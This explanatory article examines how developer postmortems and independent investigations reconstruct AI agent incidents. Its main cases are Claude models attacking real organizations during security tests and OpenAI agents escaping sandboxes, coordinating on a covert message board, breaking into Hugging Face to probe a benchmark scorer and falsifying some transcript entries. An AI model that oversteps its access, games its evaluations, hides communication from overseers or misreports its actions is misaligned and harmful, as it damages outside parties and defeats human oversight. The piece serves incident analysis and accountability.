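# Developer Explanations and Independent Reconstructions of AI Misbehavior

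## What an official explanation claims, and what it would take to check it

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that builds the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained the break-ins by saying that Claude believed those systems were part of a simulated exercise. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly retracted that explanation, saying that the company's researchers should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed when they had only Claude's own statements to go on. The two posts cover the same break-ins but differ over why the models went ahead, which is also the part outsiders find hardest to check.

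An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task with little supervision. When an agent does something harmful or deceptive, the first explanation usually comes from the company that built the model. This developer account may be a postmortem, a blog post, a technical report or a note in a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. An independent reconstruction is an attempt by people outside the company to establish what happened and why.

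Outside investigators start at a disadvantage because the company has the model, the logs and the training history. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises, using records that OpenAI supplied.

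The basic record is the transcript, which covers one run of a model and contains its instructions, its reasoning, its actions and their results. The actions are tool calls, such as running a command or opening a web page. The reasoning is the chain of thought, text that the model writes before it acts or answers. This text is an unreliable record of the model's motives, because models leave some things out of it and what they include may mislead.

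A transcript records a model's behavior. Someone who holds the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can also run, alter and inspect it. Training changes the weights, so an investigator has to know which snapshot, or fixed version, produced the behavior. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who tried to reproduce it on the Opus 4.6 that customers later used would be testing different weights.

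### Four explanations for one act

A model might attack a real company's server during a hacking exercise for several reasons. It may have identified the server as real and off limits, and attacked because that served its goal. It may have mistaken the server for a simulated one. It may have identified the server as real but interpreted unclear instructions as permission to attack it. Or the software around the model may have been at fault, for instance because engineers left open a connection they meant to close.

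The transcript of the attack could look much the same in all four cases. The explanations differ in what they predict the model would do if one fact were changed.

| Explanation | Someone tells the model plainly that the target is real | Someone tells it plainly that the target is off limits | Engineers repair the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing pursuit of a goal | It continues | It continues, perhaps by another route | It looks for another way through |
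| Sincere factual error | It stops | It stops | It stays inside the exercise |
| Misread or ambiguous instructions | It continues | It stops | It stays inside the exercise |
| Fault in the surrounding software | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | The harm disappears, whichever model is running |

Real episodes fit these idealized cases loosely. The case of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, comes closest to misread instructions. Its task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The fictional target had the same name as a real company. According to Anthropic, the model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared the name and could be reached from the exercise network. The instructions did not state which systems were in scope.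 Telling Opus 4.7 that its target was real would therefore have given it no new information. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

That result favors the third explanation, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7, which almost never questioned an assumption that let it continue. Anthropic's researchers called its conduct reckless.

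The same incidents also involved a software fault. A misconfiguration had left the exercises open to the internet, although the instructions said there was no access. In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs its commands. The fault explains how Claude could reach real companies, but not why models with the same unintended access behaved differently. An internal research model broke off its attack after recognizing a real company, and Opus 4.7 did not. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents both to the company's operational security and to the models' own reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These explanations are compatible, because a software fault can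 be a necessary cause of the harm while one of the other explanations accounts for the models' conduct.

Knowing pursuit and sincere error are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. A model might interpret every ambiguous sign in whatever way lets it continue, and so reach a false conclusion that it never really tested. Anthropic's researchers came to describe some of Claude's behavior as this kind of biased reasoning. Such a model might ignore hints that its target is real but still stop when someone says so outright.

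### What it means to say that a model intended something

An intent claim is a statement about what a model believed, what it was aiming at, or what it would have done in different circumstances. It does not imply consciousness and can be read as a prediction about behavior. Read this way, "the model believed that the server was simulated" means roughly that the model treats servers differently when it has information that they are real, and would have left this one alone with that information. "The model was aiming at the flag" means that it would try a second route if the first one closed, and would stop once it had the flag. If someone makes an intent claim but cannot name a change in circumstances that would alter the model's behavior, outsiders have nothing to test.

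A false statement alone is weak evidence of intent to deceive. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence that research into AI misbehavior needs, collects situations in which a model says false things without trying to fool anyone, such as when it is told to be sarcastic, to answer with the knowledge of a medieval peasant, or to play a game called "Wrong Answers Only". These situations test whether probes, which are detectors that look for deception in a model's internal activity, pick up an intention to deceive or only a falsehood. A person reading a transcript faces the same problem. A hacking exercise is a kind of role-play, and the false sentence "this is a simulation" might be an error, part of the role, or an excuse.

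METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two separate scales for rating incidents. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or using resources that nobody meant it to have. Deceptiveness is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users, erasing records or choosing the approach least likely to get it caught.

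METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the grading rules for overreach and deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active human investigation or an effort to shut it down. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier, using how hard it would have been for a human to do the same for overreach, and how hard it would have been to discover reliably for deception.

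The catalogue holds 44 incidents. In 25 of them the agent showed elements of both overreach and deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These counts don't measure how often agents misbehave. METR took 21 of the 44 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, which probably reflects which companies publish detailed accounts more than whose models misbehave. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

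Because the overreach scale uses the word "knowingly", scoring an incident on it requires a claim about intent. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The model overreached badly if it knew that the registry was real, but if it sincerely took it for a replica, it is not obvious that it overreached at all in METR's sense, although the harm was the same. Deceptiveness is easier to score from the record, since a reader can find a false report or a deleted log unless the agent hid it well. Anthropic's researchers found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

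### Levels of access

What the company hands over determines which claims about intent an outsider can test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools as the information that helps distinguish one cause from another. METR asked for more after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In practice, the degree of access varies.

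Anyone can query a public model to find out whether it will attack a realistic target in a reconstruction of the scenario. This cannot show what the model in the incident would do, because that was often a different model under different conditions. An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic ran its security tests without the safeguards it puts on its released models.

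Users also have transcripts of their own sessions. A programmer whose agent reported that every test had passed can check the transcript to see whether the agent ran the tests. But one customer's transcripts cannot show how common false reports are among all customers.

When a company shares private transcripts with investigators, they can establish the order of events and what the agents wrote at each step. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and could follow agents as they joined an attack that the agents recognized as outside their assigned tasks. Transcripts don't show what an agent would have done if the facts had been different. They can also be inaccurate or incomplete. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale, and that the data missed a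 small part of the activity.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a potential adversary should treat its transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input. He adds that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do, so for now this concern is a reason to check the logging, not to discard the transcripts.

Investigators with the right to query the exact snapshot can resample its behavior. They restart the model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what it has seen, and count how often it acts the same way. This lets them test, for example, whether the model would have stopped if someone had told it the truth. Resampling can show that a model has a tendency, but not where the tendency came from. Outsiders sometimes get this access. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and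 colleagues (2026) worked with a pre-release snapshot at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July Anthropic said that METR's planned review of its incidents would include sampling access to the models as well as all the transcripts.

Investigators need both the weights and the training records for that. They could then search for similar episodes during training and see whether the model earned reward for them. METR would also like developers to retrain a model without part of its data and see whether its behavior changes. Even this level of access does not settle what a model believed at a given moment. Anthropic has all of this material for Mythos 5, but its researchers could not find a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, and they considered their readings of its internal activity inconclusive on their own.

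An outside review can also be done without any of these. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but let the review appear without redactions. Reviewers who have only a developer's report can find gaps and weak arguments in it, but they cannot check its descriptions of transcripts against the transcripts themselves.

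### How much a piece of evidence should count

Suppose that an investigator has two explanations left. Either the model knew that its target was real and attacked anyway ("intended"), or it took the target for a simulation ("mistaken"). The odds of the first against the second are its probability divided by the probability of the other. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence on those odds:

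new odds = old odds × P(evidence if intended) / P(evidence if mistaken)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If both explanations predict the evidence about equally well, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change, even if the evidence looks striking.

The numbers in this example are invented. The investigator starts with a 20% chance that the model knew, or odds of 1 to 4. The transcript contains the sentence "this is a simulation". A mistaken model would write something like this 95% of the time. A model that knew better might still write it 80% of the time, because its instructions had described a simulation from the start and the sentence gives it a reason to carry on. Multiplying the odds by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, lowers them from 0.25 to 0.21, so the chance that the model knew falls from 20% to about 17%.

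Now the investigator restarts the run just before the attack and tells the model plainly that the server belongs to a real company outside the exercise. Suppose a mistaken model would continue 5% of the time after reading this, and a model that had known all along would continue 60% of the time. If the model continues, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. The odds that it knew rise from 0.21 to about 2.5, or a 72% chance. If the model stops, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, and the chance drops to 8%.

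If a model stops after being corrected, that is weaker evidence about whether it already knew the fact than if it continues. A model that knew might also stop, because the correction both supplies the fact and shows that somebody is watching, and a model could respond to either.

The investigator cannot multiply by 12 again each time the test is repeated. A hundred replays from one point in one transcript all sample the same model in the same situation, so they provide a better estimate of a single rate. The result also depends heavily on the assumed probabilities, which nobody has measured. If a model that had known all along would continue only 10% of the time after a plain correction, the ratio for continuing is 2 instead of 12, and the chance that the model knew is 30% instead of 72%.

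## Splitting an account into claims: OpenAI on the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI gave four main accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026: a statement on July 21, an update on July 28, a conference talk on August 5 and a technical report on August 26. They agree on most of what the agents did but differ on how OpenAI found out, what the agents were after and when the trouble started. Hugging Face could check some of the claims against its own logs, but others depended on records that only OpenAI held, so an outsider can learn more by assessing each claim separately than by asking whether the whole account was accurate.

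### The intrusion in order

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, many of which it had cut off from the internet. It connected the sandboxes to Artifactory, a program that downloads software packages and keeps copies, so that the agents could still install software. Agents in separate sandboxes could all reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On May 8 an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but wrote a file there in the process. On May 12 another agent, which needed a missing database file, left a note in Artifactory asking whoever had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26 agents had also found a flaw that let them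 reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents going online without permission.

Training continued. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that work on a new "highly persistent" model began on June 11. This was apparently the internal research model that later led the intrusion. During training, it could read messages that earlier models had left.

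On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage. Responders investigated on July 5, found an unauthorized administrator account, and took the system offline to rebuild it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

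Agents regained internet access on July 8 and had a new message board the same day. On July 9 they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for attacks. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible.

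OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own systems, which agents were also attacking by then. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

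### The July 21 statement, claim by claim

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement a day after making that connection and described the findings as preliminary. The statement mixes claims of fact (what the agents did and which models ran them) with claims about discovery (who noticed), motive (what the agents were after) and cause (what made it possible). OpenAI later added updates above the original text. Fortune (2026) quoted the central sentences on July 21, so readers can confirm that OpenAI did not reword them afterwards.

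In the table, a correction replaces wording that turned out to be wrong or misleading. An addition leaves the original wording in place. An omission is something OpenAI left out even though people there already knew it.

| Claim | First wording, July 21 | Later wording | Who could have checked it in July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: the models | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" | July 28: a research prototype never meant for release. August 26: this model led the intrusion | Only OpenAI | Correction |
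| Fact: what the agents took | "test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database" | August 26: also production credentials and four private code repositories | Hugging Face, from its logs | Addition |
| Fact: containment | "a highly isolated environment" | July 28: agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory. August 5: agents had first got out in May | Only OpenAI | Omission |
| Discovery | "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally" | August 5: an alert about OpenAI's own systems, then a match with what Hugging Face had found | Hugging Face | Omission |
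| Motive | The models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" | August 26: most agents already had the flag, and some had left their own task to help the group | Only OpenAI, from the chains of thought | Correction |
| Cause: cooperation | No mention | August 5: agents had shared a message board since May | Only OpenAI | Omission |
| Cause: missed warnings | No mention | August 26: staff saw the message board in late May and again on June 27 | Only OpenAI | Omission |
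| Cause: training | No mention | August 26: training had rewarded similar behavior | Only OpenAI | Addition |

None of these marks implies deceit. An honest company and an evasive one would both get some wording wrong a day into an investigation, so the errors are very weak evidence of evasion. The omissions are stronger evidence, but the people who wrote the statement may not have known what a colleague had seen in May.

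Much of the statement held up. OpenAI named the right benchmark and both models, disclosed that it had run them with reduced safeguards, and described how the models got out through the package software. The claim in its July 28 update that it had found no other activity as severe has also held up so far. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), but it still ranks the Hugging Face intrusion as the worst of its kind.

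The word "pre-release" described OpenAI's plans for the model, so only OpenAI could correct it. The correction also matters for regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points to a gap in the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents with their most powerful general-purpose models, but only once a model is on the market, and this one never was.

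OpenAI also wrote on July 28 that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later it added that another internal model had regained administrator access inside OpenAI on July 19, using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, but its later training was different. The July 28 statement is still true because it covers only Hugging Face and only models due for release, but it would be wrong to infer from it that no model related to Astra was involved in the July events.

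### How OpenAI found out

The security alert at OpenAI came six days after the attack on Hugging Face's servers had ended. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody there connected it to the attack. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced some of the credentials. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. Most readers of OpenAI's account would conclude that OpenAI had detected the attack, because the sentence about its security team comes directly after a description of the attack.

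OpenAI knew this when it published the statement. It is listed in the table as an omission, not a correction, because the sentence is accurate about the July 19 alert and OpenAI credits Hugging Face in the next paragraph with detecting and stopping the attack on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face was the only outsider that could have objected to the wording, and it was working closely with OpenAI at the time. The statement ends with a quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for the collaboration.

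### A starting date that kept moving

OpenAI's July 21 statement contains no dates for the agents' actions. Its July 28 update added seven bullet points, which Fortune (2026) compared with a 23-page report from Hugging Face. OpenAI did not mention the message board in either the statement or the update, although early on July 20 its responders had disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents were using for messages.

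The public learned of the message board on August 5, when two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, spoke at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference. They traced the origins of the intrusion to early May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, noted that companies usually disclose such details in writing, whereas OpenAI had accepted an invitation to give a talk. Outsiders had to work from a video. Willison, who built a timeline from it, was unsure whether the speakers meant a training run in May or a test of a finished model. The distinction matters because a model that finds a message board during training can learn to rely on one. The technical report later confirmed that it was a training run.

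Forlini understood from the talk that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, contradicted this on X in August: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, supports part of Stuckey's account. Responders rebuilt Artifactory to fix a security problem, which erased the messages as a side effect. But some employees had been aware of the communications. One team had seen message-board activity in late May, and the responders of June 27 had explicitly described the board. In the technical report, OpenAI narrowed its claim, saying that the "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" had not understood that the board existed or what it meant.

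The technical report's narrative begins on May 8, but a table at the back lists a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on April 20.

OpenAI also worded its main admission in two ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have". OpenAI concedes a fault only in the second wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out the difference two days later.

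### What the agents were after

On July 21 OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were hyperfocused on the benchmark. The phrase "test solutions" is ambiguous. To solve an ExploitGym task, a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve the flag, so a stolen solution could be either the flag or the method of getting it.

According to OpenAI's August post, most of the agents had already worked out the flag from code that the benchmark's makers had published. Some had also read the makers' paper, which describes a scorer that also checks whether the model exploited the intended flaw. So they kept attacking Hugging Face, in some cases days after finding the flag. OpenAI's own version of the scorer had no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores. METR and Redwood Research independently concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the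 scorer worked.

A model trying to get the flag should stop once it has it, but these agents kept going. Their behavior fits much better with trying to pass the test, or to satisfy a scorer they imagined. But OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as trying to cheat "by finding the solutions online". Someone who reads only that report, which is the longer and more formal of the two documents, will come away with something close to the July explanation.

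"Hyperfocused" also doesn't describe all the agents. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, meaning it had left its own task to help the others. Another saw what was happening on the message board and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents attacked for their own task, some attacked for the group and some refused, so no single motive explains the behavior of all "the models."

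To support its new explanation, OpenAI reported that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that hard tasks led agents to the board, but weaker evidence about why. An agent that can't solve its task also spends longer looking around, so it has more chances to find the board by accident.

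OpenAI also changed its view of what kind of event this was. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it was still updating in September, the company explains that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models that turned to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard. In the August documents it also linked this behavior to rewards during training, an explanation that outsiders could not test in July and mostly still can't. By November OpenAI had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported. In July it had described the same kind of environment as "highly isolated".

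Some of the claims that OpenAI added in August concern conditions that were not present during the incident. It wrote that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had since improved its monitors specifically to catch the kinds of behavior seen in this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well monitors from early July would have done. It also wrote that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of a released product. One part of the technical report gives this figure for ChatGPT, and another gives a similar figure from "preliminary experiments" with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People outside the company cannot easily tell whether these are separate experiments.

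### What Hugging Face could learn from its logs

Hugging Face published two accounts of its own. The first, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came out on July 16 and draws on more than 17,000 recorded events. In late July the company released a far more detailed timeline. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

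The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. Much of this happened before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face's servers could not have recorded it. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine that the agents used as a base. They matched these logs to the platform's records and deciphered most of the agents' encrypted commands with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. They ran this model on their own computers because commercial models had refused to process real attack code.

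With this material, Hugging Face could establish which commands the agents ran, when they ran them and which files they opened, without relying on OpenAI's account. But the 17,600 actions it recovered may not be all the agents took. Hugging Face also had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the corrected figures as about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

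Comparing the two companies' logs reveals a discrepancy that an outsider could not have found from one set alone. According to Dubach, the first command with full administrator rights that Hugging Face recovered from the outside machine ran at 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI puts the first code execution on what appears to be the same machine at 08:30 that day, and the first confirmed administrator access, still limited to one command at a time, at 11:34. The companies may be counting different events, or OpenAI's records may lack the earliest commands.

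Hugging Face could not tell from its logs whose model it was dealing with. On July 16 it thought the model might be either a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight one that had none, but both guesses were wrong. It had the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server as a clue, but an address only identifies a machine that the traffic passed through, and an attacker could have broken into OpenAI first. The two companies established whose model it was by comparing credentials.

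Hugging Face hedged its account of the agent's motive. It wrote "as far as we were able to infer" when saying that the agent had guessed the platform might host the benchmark's solutions, and "we believe" when saying that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. By then OpenAI had published its own explanation and was contributing to Hugging Face's report, so the two companies' agreement is not two independent findings.

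The logs offer some evidence about motive that does not depend on OpenAI. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark. A thief looking for valuable data would probably have taken more. But the logs can't show whether the agents were looking for the answers or trying to learn how the scorer judged them, because they would have opened the same files either way.

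### What critics found missing from the August report

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use as they are or rewrite. OpenAI did not respond to her question about this. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot judge whether the agents broke an explicit rule or took advantage of a gap in their instructions. One agent wrote that "the system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", which suggests that it understood the limits of its task, but this is a single agent's paraphrase, and OpenAI selected it for publication.

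Forlini also found OpenAI's 37-page report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report is almost entirely prose, with a table of events at the end, and its most specific message between agents is a hypothetical example.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, also objected that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. The objection about the models is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI quoted a good deal of the agents' reasoning in the accompanying post, though only in short excerpts it chose. The objection about employees is harder to answer, because neither document explains why the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27, or why the team that saw the message board in May did not get word to the people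 who rebuilt Artifactory in July. Mowshowitz considered this the most alarming failure.

OpenAI's account has smaller gaps too. OpenAI dated the Artifactory outage to late on July 4 and the alert to July 5 without explaining the delay. It also did not settle whether mistakes by outside infrastructure providers contributed. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked why OpenAI had not been monitoring these tests much earlier if it already had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory.

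When reporters pressed OpenAI on why employees who knew about the message board had not alerted security leaders, a spokesperson repeated the sentence about hindsight and added that continuing work would lead to further improvements. OpenAI's report said the company was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and testing. That review is internal, and Redwood Research stated that OpenAI's investigation process was outside the scope of its inquiry with METR.

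Delangue had asked OpenAI to release redacted logs from the agents, and wants the law to require such releases. The logs would help answer questions about the agents, but they would not show what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. State attorneys general have a better chance of finding that out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in the week the report came out, and that others had asked it to preserve internal documents.

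## Finding the records and measuring what is missing

When Wijk and colleagues started work at OpenAI on the evening of July 29, they had about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. When they finished on August 16, they had about 1,300 transcripts and nearly all the messages from the main board, and they had substantially rewritten their report twice. An investigator who works from a company's logs needs to know how much is missing, how the company chose what to hand over, and whether anyone has altered the logs. The investigators could measure how much was missing fairly well because the agents had left two separate records of the same events.

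### Two records of the same events

The main message board was a folder in Artifactory's cache, and agents posted to it by creating subfolders whose names were the messages. OpenAI's July 20 copy of the folder held about 20 million items, of which roughly 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". Agents used this prefix because their usual tool for reading the cache listed items in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top.

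The figure of 1.2 million overstates how much the agents communicated, because they shared each file by cutting it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posting each piece as a separate entry. After reassembling the pieces, Wijk and colleagues counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They believe their sorting rules missed a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages, which would bring the combined total to more than 70,000.

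They did not hold the other 18.8 million items, but they went through them with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Based on a random sample, more than 90% of those items came from agents trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and less than 5% came from ordinary use of the software.

The second record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's final batch contained 1,196 of them, 1,074 from its internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest appeared only in earlier batches.

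The board recorded the messages agents posted, and the transcripts recorded each agent's actions. Each message should therefore appear both on the board and in the transcript of the agent that posted it. If a message on the board has no matching action, a transcript is missing or incomplete.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

To measure the gap, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted between July 7 and July 13, leaving out pieces of files. They told an AI agent to search every transcript for the action that had written each message, and to try other methods if the first attempt failed. The appendix to their report gives these results:

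| What the search found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| A likely author, but the message is later than the end of the transcript | 3 |
| A clear author, but a reset had wiped that part of the transcript | 2 |
| A likely author, but no matching action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| A likely author of a script that posted the message, but not the moment when it did so | 1 |
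| No author | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. The table lists seven messages with an author but no exact action, while the text beside it gives six. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, that one message had no identifiable author.

How much could be missing if a sample of 100 looks this good? Suppose that a share p of all messages came from agents whose transcripts OpenAI did not supply. The chance that a random message is traceable is then 1 − p, and the chance that all 100 are traceable is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when

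p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If the search had traced all 100 messages, the investigators could have said with 95% confidence that the missing share was below about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size.

The search failed once, however, so the calculation has to allow for one failure. The chance of finding at most one untraceable message is (1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.047. The best estimate of the missing share is 1%, but the data are compatible with anything up to about 4.7%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. The best estimate supports that description, but the sample alone only just rules out a figure below 95%.

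An agent's transcript can be incomplete. For about seven of the 100 messages, the search found an author but no exact action, or no author at all. The investigators therefore estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of board activity, though the same kind of calculation allows for up to about 13% missing.

The test has gaps that a larger sample would not fix. It covers agents in proportion to how much they posted, so it would almost certainly miss an agent that posted once and then did something drastic. It cannot detect agents that read the board without posting. It also treats the board as the complete list of messages, although agents communicated elsewhere too. They had used another Artifactory board about five hours before setting up the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages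 that agents sent through Artifactory. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully.

### What the first selection could have hidden

During their second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators had run an earlier version of this test on the roughly 285 transcripts they then held. Of the 100 messages they sampled, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they identified the author for only three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified the author for six. The first search had missed half of the authors it could have found, which is a reason to be careful with any result that depends on an AI agent failing to find something.

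Fifteen messages are also too few for a precise estimate. Six out of 15 is compatible with a true share between about 16% and 68%. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. After an allowance for authors that this search also missed, the share of relevant activity in the first transcripts comes to roughly 30%. By then the investigators had submitted an expanded draft, with a warning that they might be missing important events. OpenAI deserves credit for running the larger test, which confirmed the outsiders' doubts about the data it had given them, and for then providing more data.

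A separate problem was that OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses, its internal systems, or the security flaws that the agents exploited. Such a search finds mostly attackers' transcripts, whatever proportion of agents took part. An investigator who had only these transcripts could not have estimated how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of the attack.

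For the final batch, OpenAI instead searched for any ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board's location in the cache. That made it possible to calculate what share of the board's users joined the attack. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined, as did more than 90% of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began. The second figure is more informative because many of the other agents had little chance to take part.

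The first selection also left out much of what led to the attack. The attack grew out of the work of agents that spent July 9 and 10 studying the scorer, but those agents would have shown few signs of an intrusion. After the second visit, the investigators still did not know how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had also mistaken "PHASEONE", one of the most common words on the board, for a stage in a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. It usually referred to one agent that had directed much of the work and, while active, had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

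OpenAI's list of intrusion signs included the location of the message board. A search for any one of the signs should therefore also have found most of the later transcripts, so OpenAI presumably narrowed the results further. This uncertainty is a good argument for simple search rules. An outsider can work out that the final search left out agents that never mentioned the board, agents taking other tests, and other models.

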